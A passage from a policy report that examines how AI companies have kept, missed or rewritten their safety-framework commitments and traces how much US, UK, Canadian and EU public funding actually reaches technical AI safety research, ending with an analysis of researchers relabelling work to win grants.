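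A high score does not show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed next averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fit the commitments. Testing this would have required a record of each company's practices before it signed.

### Promises kept, missed and rewritten

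The best example of frameworks working as intended comes from 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a new model and could not rule out that it might help someone make a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, all three then reported releasing the models with stronger security, tighter controls on use and real-time monitoring. These measures cost money and can irritate customers, so the companies gave something up by adopting them, although the evidence that they did so comes from the companies themselves.

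Six companies that had agreed to publish a framework, including Mistral in France and Zhipu AI in China, had not done so when Stelling and colleagues checked. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in mid-2026. When Mistral received a failing grade for safety that July, it told Axios that anyone can download its models, so the businesses that use them can build in the controls they need. This is a serious argument about who should control a model, but it does not explain why Mistral promised a framework and never published one.

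xAI missed one promise and weakened others. An early draft of its framework included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document on a model's tests, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. Grok 4's hacking ability also exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. xAI had also dropped its commitment to have outside teams attack its safeguards, and a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" had become "may notify".

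Google DeepMind strengthened its safety framework in some ways and weakened it in others. It announced version 3.0 in September 2025 under the title "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework", and reviewers later credited the company with extending the framework to manipulation and to models used inside the company. But some wording became less exact. The previous version set a threshold for a model that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also removed the names of the three councils responsible for governance and allowed itself to consider competitors' risks when deciding on a release.

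Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording at either company. They add that a company may weaken a document while improving its practice, or because it has learned that the original promise was a poor one. Without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether either explanation applies.

Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when it removed from its framework the commitment to pause on its own, and it published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues report one argument for such changes, which is that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. A company that must stop work if a test finds danger has a motive to choose a test that won't find any. The other common argument is about competition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Anthropic, has warned that fixed thresholds could put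 a company at a disadvantage if its rivals continue with weaker safeguards.

Both arguments are reasonable, but the second defeats the purpose of the promise. A commitment to pause alone matters only when rivals have not paused, so it means very little if the company can withdraw it because they haven't. Anthropic's old framework already included a partial exception, under which the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached the same abilities first. It would then publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

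### The index of July 2026

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven reviewers looked at evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, from December 2025. An overall score of 4.0 is an A, and 0 is an F.

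| Company | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, Dec 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
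| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | not graded | F |

The leaders' overall scores barely changed. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because of a difference of 0.03, which is meaningless given that the panel has a new member and the institute has added indicators on safety incidents and military use. xAI's fall is large enough to take seriously, though the company failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, so reviewers had less information.

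The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework grade rose anyway, because reviewers still judged its framework the most detailed and credited its provisions for outside review. A legislator who looked only at the grade would not have known that Anthropic had retreated from its most demanding promise.

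Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. All three would want several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms that each could verify. None has said what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it.

Meta's case shows why a company's conduct needs to be checked separately from its written policies. Reviewers thought its whistleblower policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee or critic.

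The index has its own slant. As Axios pointed out, the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is a policy position unrelated to keeping promises. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, so agreement between the two assessments is not independent confirmation.

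### What makes a promise breakable

A company can break a promise only if the promise specifies when it applies. Many frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift", the extra help a model might give an attacker, without defining how much help is meaningful. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is more exact. It is reached when progress equal to the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model takes a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months.

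The company also has to state what it will do. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at its most serious thresholds until it had adequate safeguards. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so it could leave the system running without breaking its policy.

The deadline in a safety promise matters because a company can do the promised work too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work on a model only after OpenAI's staff had been using it widely for some time. A promise to test before public release would not cover that internal use.

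People outside a company need to be able to check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic agreed to outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. None of the 12 companies in SaferAI's assessment promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

If a company promises to "take appropriate steps if a model poses a severe risk," it is hard to show that the company has broken its promise. A more specific version, with invented figures, might read, "If a model completes more than 20 of these 50 weapons-related tasks, we will not release it until outside testers get past its safeguards in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. We will run the tasks before staff begin using the model and every three months afterwards, and the testers will publish the results." A legislator could tell whether the company had kept this promise without technical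 training, though specialists would still have to judge whether 20 tasks is too many.

The company could also rewrite the promise just before it applied. Publishing every old version, with reasons for each change, would let outsiders see such changes. Committing to announce any weakening several months in advance would make it harder for the company to drop a promise as soon as it became burdensome.

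## How much public research money reaches technical AI safety work?

Governments also make promises about AI safety, often by announcing research funding. To check such a promise, a legislator needs to know how much of the money the government has awarded and how much of that pays for technical AI safety research, meaning work on methods for making AI systems behave as intended or for finding out whether they do. Agencies advertise what they plan to spend but rarely publish how much reaches technical safety work, partly because specialists disagree about which projects count.

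The most detailed US estimate comes from a hand count of NSF grants from 2018 to 2022. By that count, 10 to 15 per cent of the agency's computer-science money for AI went to trustworthy AI, a term US agencies use that covers more than safety, and about 6 per cent went to robustness and safety. By 2026 the US government had promised more than $5 billion for using AI in science, while the US and British grants that outsiders can trace to technical safety work came to tens of millions in total.

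### How the Federation of American Scientists counted grants

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examined grants from NSF's computer-science directorate, which the federation describes as the main funder of AI research within the agency. NSF had published no overview of its spending on trustworthy AI, so the researchers built one from the agency's public awards database.

The researchers searched the database for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "reinforcement learning". They kept the search broad to catch nearly every AI grant, and it returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year, many of which had little to do with AI. They then randomly selected 100 grants from each year, for a total of 500 out of about 5,000.

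They then read each grant's title and abstract, excluded grants that were not about AI, and sorted the rest by main aim. The table shows the results.

| Main aim | Example of a project | Share of AI money |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Choosing training data so that an image-recognition system learns useful patterns instead of accidental ones | about 6% |
| Interpretability | Finding out which features of a résumé make a ranking program score it highly | about 2% |
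| Fairness | Training a model out of racial or gender bias | about 2% |
| Privacy | An algorithm that lets a model learn without private data | rose from under 1% to 5% or more |
| Capabilities, or applying AI to another field | A model that sets a record on a vision benchmark, or an analysis of rainfall data | about 85–90% |

About 18 per cent of the money went to projects that had trustworthy AI as their first, second or third aim.

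For privacy, the study's summary reports a rise from 0.1 to about 5 per cent, while the body reports a rise from under 1 per cent in 2018 to over 6 per cent in 2022. Only the final figures conflict, and the difference is small in practice, because one percentage point in a sample of this size corresponds to less than one average grant.

The federation found no clear rise or fall in the total share over the five years, even though official documents increasingly stressed trustworthy AI. National research plans made it an objective in 2016 and 2019 and emphasised it more strongly in 2023, and NSF's budget proposal for 2024 promised to advance "the frontiers of trustworthy AI". But the sample ended in September 2022, before the 2023 plan and the budget proposal came out, so the study shows only that the earlier plans had no obvious effect on grants.

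### How far to trust the percentages

An abstract describes what a researcher intends to do. The federation did not read the full applications or the papers that came out of the grants, so a project counted as robustness research even if it did not improve robustness. The method could also miss safety work described only in a full application.

Sorting the grants also took judgement. One of the study's examples is a new method that scores better on a benchmark and is also easier to interpret. The researchers would class that as capabilities work with interpretability as a second aim, but another reader could treat interpretability as the main aim and count the whole grant as trustworthy AI. The federation describes its estimates as neither exact nor conclusive, and it did not report whether a second reader would have sorted the grants the same way. It published the sample with its decisions,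 so a sceptic can sort the grants again.

The researchers also had to discard the grants that were not about AI, which made the sample smaller. Suppose 60 of the 100 grants in one year concern AI, and 6 per cent of those, or three or four grants, are about robustness. The usual margin of error for a share p in a sample of n is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/60), or about 6 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 12 per cent. Combining five such years would give 300 AI grants and a margin of just under 3 points, so the five-year average is much more reliable than the figure for any single year.

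These margins apply to a count of grants, but the federation estimated shares of money, which are less stable because a few large grants can dominate them. Suppose the 60 grants are worth $30 million, of which $1.8 million, or 6 per cent, is for robustness. If one robustness grant had been worth $5 million instead of $500,000, the robustness share would have been 18 per cent.

The samples are so small that finding no trend is weak evidence that nothing changed. If trustworthy AI had doubled from 10 to 20 per cent of AI grants between 2018 and 2022, the researchers would have expected to find about 6 such grants in the first sample and 12 in the last, a gap that chance could explain. The study's own results suggest that something may have changed. If robustness, interpretability and fairness stayed near 6, 2 and 2 per cent while privacy rose from almost nothing to 5 per cent, the total should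 have risen from about 10 to about 15 per cent. Either the other categories fell or random variation hid the rise.

The sample came only from NSF's computer-science directorate, so the percentages can be turned into dollars only for that directorate. It spent $342 million on AI in 2024, according to NSF. If the old shares of 10 to 15 per cent still applied that year, about $34 million to $51 million went to trustworthy AI, including about $20 million for robustness and safety. A witness might apply the same shares to NSF's total AI spending, which the federation put at nearly $800 million a year, and tell a committee that NSF spends $80 million to $120 million on trustworthy AI. The study doesn't support that figure, because it doesn't show what the other directorates spent.

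NSF also awards fewer than half of the federal government's AI grants. In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) counted 19,459 AI grants between 2017 and May 2023, of which NSF awarded about 8,800, the Navy 2,300 and the National Institutes of Health 2,000. AI's share of all federal grants stayed at 8 to 9 per cent. Their commercial database puts AI and image processing in a single category, and they did not separate out safety research. Some of the other agencies' grants surely count as safety research. For instance, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI during those years. The federation's estimate therefore covers only part of what the government spent.

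### Why "robustness" overstates work on frontier models

The share for safety work on the most capable AI systems was almost certainly much smaller than the 6 per cent for robustness and safety overall, so a legislator worried about those systems could misread that figure.

The federation's category covers any project that helps an AI system cope with unfamiliar situations or deliberate tampering. It includes both teaching a crop-monitoring camera to work in fog and testing whether a chatbot can deceive its supervisors. The study does not report how many grants were of each kind, but the second kind was probably uncommon because the last grants in the sample predate the release of ChatGPT. The federation also recommended that NSF concentrate on making large models such as GPT-4 more trustworthy, which suggests that the agency was not already funding much of this work.

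Some lessons from attacks on image classifiers carried over to language models. But the word "robustness" in a project's abstract is not an argument that its results will hold for more advanced systems.

The 6 per cent could also leave out relevant work, because a grant to study the inner workings of a large language model would be counted under interpretability. Adding the two categories gives about 8 per cent, a higher upper limit on the share for research on whether AI systems behave as intended. The portion of that research that concerned frontier models is unknown.

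### From a $20 million announcement to 11 grants

Spending is easier to trace when a programme funds only safety research. In 2023 NSF announced such a programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $20 million to award. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with risks from advanced AI, had negotiated with the agency for about a year and funded part of the programme. Good Ventures, a related foundation, was also a partner.

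The call for proposals was broad, inviting work on the internal logic of trained models, to find behaviour that outside testing would miss, and on ways to detect strange behaviour while a system is in use. But it excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better general performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks. For example, a team could have applied to teach an existing image classifier to recognise images unlike anything in its training, but not to build a larger classifier because it would make fewer mistakes.

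This rule addressed safety-washing a year before Ren and colleagues warned about it. It also made applicants responsible for explaining what their method would add. The proposals are not public, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether reviewers enforced the rule.

NSF announced a first round of awards totaling $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. That left $9.1 million of the original $20 million for later awards. NSF did not say in the announcement how much of the $10.9 million came from taxpayers.

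One reviewer, who was compiling a survey of research on advanced AI for an online forum, thought that only one of the grantees, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was doing relevant work. This was an impression, and the reviewer invited corrections. Another forum member replied that most of the projects looked potentially relevant from their abstracts, and doubted that Open Philanthropy, whose staff helped to evaluate the proposals, would have backed many irrelevant ones.

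NSF's summaries of the 11 projects give some support to both. Two projects are explicitly about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Harvard's project, on safety in the "near and long term", aims to provide mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. A project at UCLA and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign checks and enforces safety limits on AI systems that generate sequences, and aims to align them with human values. Five others concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. One of these, at the University of Virginia, creates rare but realistic traffic situations that might make a self-driving car fail.

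The remaining four, including Li's, develop general methods. Li's project aims to detect data unlike anything in a system's training set, and its summary does not mention generative AI. The forum reviewer was probably judging Li's wider research. Judging by the summaries alone, the reviewer's count of one looks too low because it leaves out the Harvard project, which was written with generative AI in mind.

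The answer still depends on how strict the test is. If a project has to name generative AI, two of the 11 qualify, worth about $2 million at the average award. If its method only has to be one that might carry over to advanced systems, the four general projects could count too, and perhaps some of the robotics ones, but the summaries are only one or two sentences long, too short to settle which methods might. All 11 summaries describe a safety problem and a plan for working on it, so nothing in them suggests that NSF was paying for empty work.

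### What the 2027 budget would do

NSF's AI spending has since remained large, at $700 million a year according to the Association of American Universities' *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026). For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the Trump administration requested $655.2 million for AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July 2026 hearing. It requested $4.0 billion for NSF as a whole, down from $8.75 billion in 2026. The request would cut AI spending slightly and the rest of NSF's budget by more than half.

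The $655.2 million is a total with no separate amount for safety or trustworthy AI, so a legislator could vote for it without learning whether safety research would grow or shrink.

Congress does not seem ready to accept the full cut. A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion for NSF (FABBS, *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF*, 2026), and a Senate bill would provide $8.8 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Under the administration's budget request, NSF expects to fund 7 per cent of the proposals it receives, down from 18 per cent.

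A lower success rate would make NSF more likely to reject sound projects. In 2021, the agency's director told Congress that it was already funding only half of what it could have funded. At a 7 per cent success rate, reviewers would have to choose among many good proposals on small differences, and a safety project could be rejected for reasons largely unrelated to its merit.

Even money that Congress approves may not reach researchers on time. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he did not know the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

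### The $5 billion Genesis Mission

On the day of that hearing, the administration also promoted the largest recent federal commitment to AI research. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a programme in which more than 15 agencies will use AI to speed up science. It lists 18 challenges, including the causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer, the electricity grid, quantum computers and the design of nuclear-weapon components.

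None of the 18 is research on making AI systems safe. In the federation's scheme, nearly all of this work would count as applying AI to another field. Some of it may still produce useful safety methods, since a team using AI to help certify a weapon component must show that the AI's answers are reliable. The White House never presented the mission as safety research, so this is not safety-washing. But a witness could truthfully tell a committee that the government is putting $5 billion into AI research, and a member might wrongly assume that a fair part of it pays for safety.

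Much of the $5 billion is also hard to trace. According to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), the Department of Energy is providing over $250 million for the first 278 projects. The Department of Defense said it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, and the head of NASA estimated that the agency would contribute more than $100 million over several years. These amounts total about $1.85 billion, which leaves more than $3 billion to account for.

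Companies and other partners promised over $800 million more, though some of that may not be cash. Google's $40 million, for example, is AI use and cloud-computing credits. Not all of the federal money is new, either. Kratsios told the House committee that it would come from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, at a time when total federal spending on science was set to fall.

Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that the 278 winners came from more than 5,000 applications, a success rate of under 6 per cent. A programme of this size also affects researchers who might otherwise have applied for safety grants. A university group with skills in testing AI systems can now seek funding in cancer research or materials science, where far more is available.

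### America's testing centre

The US government has an office that mainly tests AI models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its testing counts as technical safety research when it involves developing ways to find out how models behave.

The centre's budget is small. For 2026 Congress directed the institute to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre, Federal Budget IQ reported. Because the $10 million is a maximum, the institute could spend less than that on the centre and still comply.

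The administration's 2027 request would raise the centre's budget to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for testing American and foreign systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would support research and published evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Most definitions of safety research exclude checking a model's political values, so it is unclear how much of that $5 million would qualify.

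In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorising money only gives Congress permission to provide it later. For example, a 2022 law authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in 2027, but the administration requested $4.0 billion.

Burke (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported for the Associated Press that by November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after about three months. The government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office.

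Some critics feared that the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more money and influence. Either group could be right, and the centre's staff may still be doing good work in private. But while the centre publishes nothing, legislators cannot judge from its results what the $10 million is buying.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

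Britain spends more on its equivalent, the UK AI Security Institute. Burke puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, which implies that the institute receives roughly $80 million a year. Only part of that money goes to research, because the institute also uses it for its own testing and for advising the government.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is easier to classify, because it funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) described a fund of over £15 million at the launch in July 2025. By February 2026 more partners had joined, and the UK government announced that "some £27 million" would be available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

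Money described as "available" may not have reached anyone yet, but the UK AI Security Institute states that it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round. The average was about £450,000 per project, within the usual range of £50,000 to £1 million. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reported that more than 800 teams had applied, so about one in 13 succeeded. Their subjects ranged from mathematics to economics and cognitive science, and the winners included LawZero, a nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI.

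The first round of the UK government's *The Alignment Project* was roughly three times as large as that of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but taxpayers did not pay for all of it. The project's partners include British public bodies, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders. Without OpenAI's contribution, about £21.4 million of the £27 million remains, and public money can account for at most that amount. A minister who quotes the full £27 million as government spending would be exaggerating, though the companies' money does not make the research worse.

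A broad label could easily inflate the total, as other British programmes show. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most, for protecting services such as finance and healthcare from AI-related risks. System-safety engineers like Dobbe would consider this work central to safety, but someone counting only research on the models themselves would exclude most of it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate public funder, supports more technical work. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes its Safeguarded AI programme, which includes teams working on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification.

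In October 2026 the British government announced much larger sums. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported £415 million for four security programmes, including a £70 million centre that looks for software vulnerabilities, a £60 million national cyber-defence scheme and a new biosecurity laboratory. These may well protect people from harmful uses of AI, but mainly by defending computers and detecting biological threats. A minister who included them in a total for AI safety research could raise it more than tenfold without funding one more study of how models behave.

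Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute also contributes to the Alignment Project, which does not publish the size of the institute's contribution. In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose AI models, including risks from weapons and loss of human control. The European Union funds far more AI research through Horizon Europe, its main research programme, but that money serves many purposes, and working out the safety share would take a count like the federation's.

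A wider comparison suggests that governments find it easier to set up institutions than to build technical capacity. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their release. The assessment used public documents and measured arrangements, not budgets, so a country could spend heavily on research and still score poorly.

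### Announced, awarded and traceable money

The table puts these programmes side by side. "Unknown" marks an amount that the announcements and budgets described above do not reveal.

| Programme | Announced or requested | Awarded or allocated | Identifiably technical safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, all AI research, 2027 | $655.2 million | unknown | unknown |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, partly philanthropic | $10.9 million in the first round | $10.9 million, about $2 million of it explicitly on generative AI |
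| Genesis Mission | over $5 billion | over $250 million for 278 projects | none identified |
| US testing centre (formerly CAISI) | $27 million for 2027 | up to $10 million for 2026 | unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute, yearly budget | unknown | about $80 million | unknown |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly from companies and philanthropy | over £27 million in the first round | over £27 million, public share unknown |
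| UK grants for AI resilience | up to £4 million | up to £4 million | unknown |
| UK security programmes, October 2026 | £415 million | unknown | unknown |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | unknown | unknown |
| EU technical help with model risks | about €9 million | unknown | unknown |

Adding the rows together would not give a reliable total, because they cover different periods, some amounts are requests that legislatures may refuse, and part of the UK institute's yearly budget probably went into the Alignment Project and would be counted twice. The $2 million for generative AI is an estimate based on the assumption that the two projects received awards of average size.

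The two largest traceable amounts come from programmes that set out to fund safety research and published a list of winners. Other funding may do just as much good, but outsiders can't tell. Listing the safety share of NSF's $655.2 million as "unknown" doesn't mean it is zero. A legislator who treated it as zero would overlook useful projects in the general budget and think that cutting that budget wouldn't harm safety.

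NSF's missing figure would be the easiest to work out, because its award database is public. A language model could now sort every AI abstract in the database within hours, and people could check a sample of the results. That would remove the sampling error in the federation's count and bring it up to date, although the abstracts show only what applicants promised to do.

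## Do grants reward researchers for changing the label instead of the work?

An abstract that proposes safety research may describe a new project or a relabelled one. Relabelling means describing existing or planned research in a funder's favoured words without changing it. A computer scientist who has spent years making image classifiers more accurate can add "safe" and "trustworthy" to the next application in a minute, but would need much longer to learn how to study deception in language models.

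Grants probably reward relabelling when reviewers can't test applicants' claims. But the evidence comes mainly from medicine and nanotechnology, and none of it measures relabelling in AI safety grants.

### Why the word "safety" tells a funder so little

Suppose 100 researchers apply to a safety programme. Twenty do real safety work and 80 have relabelled other work. All 100 applications use the word "safety", so an application that uses it still has only a 20 per cent chance of being for real safety work. Reviewers need to look for features that are more common in real safety projects than in relabelled ones.

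Bayes' rule gives the chance that a project is real once it has passed review:

P(real | passed) = P(passed | real) × P(real) / P(passed)

Suppose an agency receives proposals for 20 real projects and 80 relabelled ones. If reviewers pass 90 per cent of the real projects and 60 per cent of the relabelled ones, 18 real projects and 48 relabelled ones get through. If the agency funds all 66, only 27 per cent of its projects will be real. Although the reviewers favoured real projects, there were four times as many relabelled ones to begin with.

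| Applicants doing real safety work | Real projects that pass | Relabelled projects that pass | Share of funded projects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 10% | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Better review helps a great deal. If reviewers pass only 10 per cent of the relabelled projects, 8 are approved instead of 48, and real safety projects rise to 69 per cent of those approved.

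More money can make things worse by attracting more relabellers. Suppose the programme becomes famous and another 100 relabellers apply, while the number of real safety researchers stays at 20. Only 10 per cent of applicants now do real safety research, as do 14 per cent of those who pass the original review. If the agency can afford 20 grants and awards them at random among the projects that pass, it will fund about three real projects on average, down from five or six before the rush. Roughly half of the safety researchers who would have won a grant now miss out, although their work is as good as before and the reviewers are no worse at judging it.

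Nobody knows the true rates for any AI safety programme. The example also treats every relabelled project as useless, which is too harsh.

### What it costs to move a scientist

If it takes a lot of money to get researchers to change subject, new funding will attract more people who only relabel their existing work. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to estimate how scientists respond when it offers money for particular topics. Getting a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic took substantial funding.

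According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures are not in the published paper's abstract, so they are best treated as rough. For comparison, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program awarded about $1 million for a whole project.

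Computer scientists can probably switch topics more easily than biologists, because they can often keep using the same machines. They still have to learn a new literature and give up their lead in the old subject. Myers (2019) wrote that virtually no major agency explicitly subsidises changes of topic, and knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. A researcher new to AI safety therefore has to compete with people who already have results, while someone who only relabels old work can present its results as if they were about AI safety.

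The high cost of moving explains why a researcher might be tempted to change only the words. But Myers did not study relabelling, so we can't infer from that work how many researchers do it.

The choice of reviewers affects whether researchers can win grants by changing only the label. At NIH, according to the online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, specialists in a scientific subject score each application, which then competes for money with others sent to the same disease institute. Specialists are good at spotting unsound science, but a panel of computer vision experts could correctly judge an image classifier to be excellent research and have little idea whether it would make AI safer.

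### Do promotional words win grants?

Relabelling is hard to measure, but researchers have counted promotional words in grant applications. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, searched funded and rejected applications for 139 such words, including "unique" and "revolutionary". The sample included 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 3,210 from researchers at one American university to NIH or NSF.

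A typical application had about one promotional word per 100. At the Danish foundation, each additional promotional word per 100 was associated with 46 per cent higher odds of funding, after adjustment for the applicant's publications, earlier grants and other differences. The estimated chance of success rose from 11 per cent for applications with the fewest promotional words to 21 per cent for those with the most.

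This correlation does not show that promotional words helped applicants win funding. Researchers with better ideas may describe them more enthusiastically, and reviewers may have been responding to the ideas. Peng and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since applications with more promotional words cited more unusual combinations of earlier research, and the funded ones led to papers in more prominent journals. But unusual combinations did not predict funding. This kind of originality therefore probably doesn't explain the correlation, though some other unmeasured quality still could.

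Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words with neutral ones, so that "a revolutionary innovation" became "a different innovation", and had a language model rate the tone. When they replaced every promotional word, the tone became less positive in about nine-tenths of the NIH and NSF applications. The experiment confirms that promotional words sound positive, but no grant reviewer read either version, so it doesn't show whether the words change funding decisions. Testing that would require giving reviewers applications that differ only in these words, and Peng and colleagues call for causal tests.

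The effect may also be smaller than the 46 per cent suggests. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on medical research. At NIH, promotional words made up 0.93 per cent of funded applications and 0.89 per cent of rejected ones, a difference of two words in an application of 5,000. After adjustment for other factors, each extra percentage point was associated with odds of funding about 1.5 times as high, but an extra point means doubling the usual number of promotional words. For a more ordinary increase of 0.4 points, the Danish figures imply that the chance of funding rises from about 17 to 20 per cent. The applicants' past performance and past grants mattered much more. This study also does not independently confirm the other, because largely the same team used applications to the same foundation from the same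 years.

Promotional words have become so common that a reviewer can learn very little from their presence. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) compiled the list of 139 words from 901,717 abstracts of funded NIH projects. At least one of the words appeared in 72 per cent of the abstracts in 1985 and 97 per cent in 2020. The researchers had no rejected applications to compare, so they could not tell whether the words helped applicants win funding.

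Funders may have encouraged the habit, and applicants may well have been repeating what they read. In a second study, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) found all but one of the same words in NIH's own funding notices. For 55 of them, changes in use in the notices were correlated with changes in use in applications. However, a word that became fashionable in both over 28 years would show this correlation even if no applicant read a notice, and the study did not match individual notices with the applications they attracted. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (2023), they found similar trends in nearly 2.4 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research, so people reading the published results may meet much the same promotional language as the grant reviewers did.

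Promotional language does not show that a researcher has relabelled their work, since an honest safety researcher may exaggerate and a relabeller may write soberly. The list of 139 words includes "robust" and "safer", but "robust" is often a technical term in AI, so counting it would not distinguish relabellers from honest safety researchers.

### How chemists became nanotechnologists

Nanotechnology is a clearer case of relabelling. The field deals with materials and devices roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size. In the 1990s its supporters in the United States campaigned for a national programme, and *Nano-Bio-Genesis* (2007) reports that their success brought a great deal of money, interest and new research centres.

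According to Slate (2016), one researcher described the word "nanotechnology" as "a 14-letter fast-track to funding". Slate reports that chemists, physicists and materials scientists publicly began calling themselves nanotechnologists almost overnight, and that years later some still admitted in private that the label was for show. An article in The Conversation gives the same account in such similar words that it should not count as independent evidence. It adds that most experts knew the pitch was more marketing than science and went along because of the promised funding.

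These accounts are good evidence that relabelling happened and that money was the reason. But they are insiders' recollections, and none of them compares projects before and after the label was adopted, so they can't show what share of the money went to old work.

Few of these scientists had to lie. A chemist who had always worked with particles 50 nanometres across was doing nanotechnology under the new definition. Broad definitions of AI safety also let researchers relabel existing work. A specialist in image classifiers can truthfully call their work robustness research, even if the funder wanted research on frontier models.

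### What federal notices ask of AI applicants

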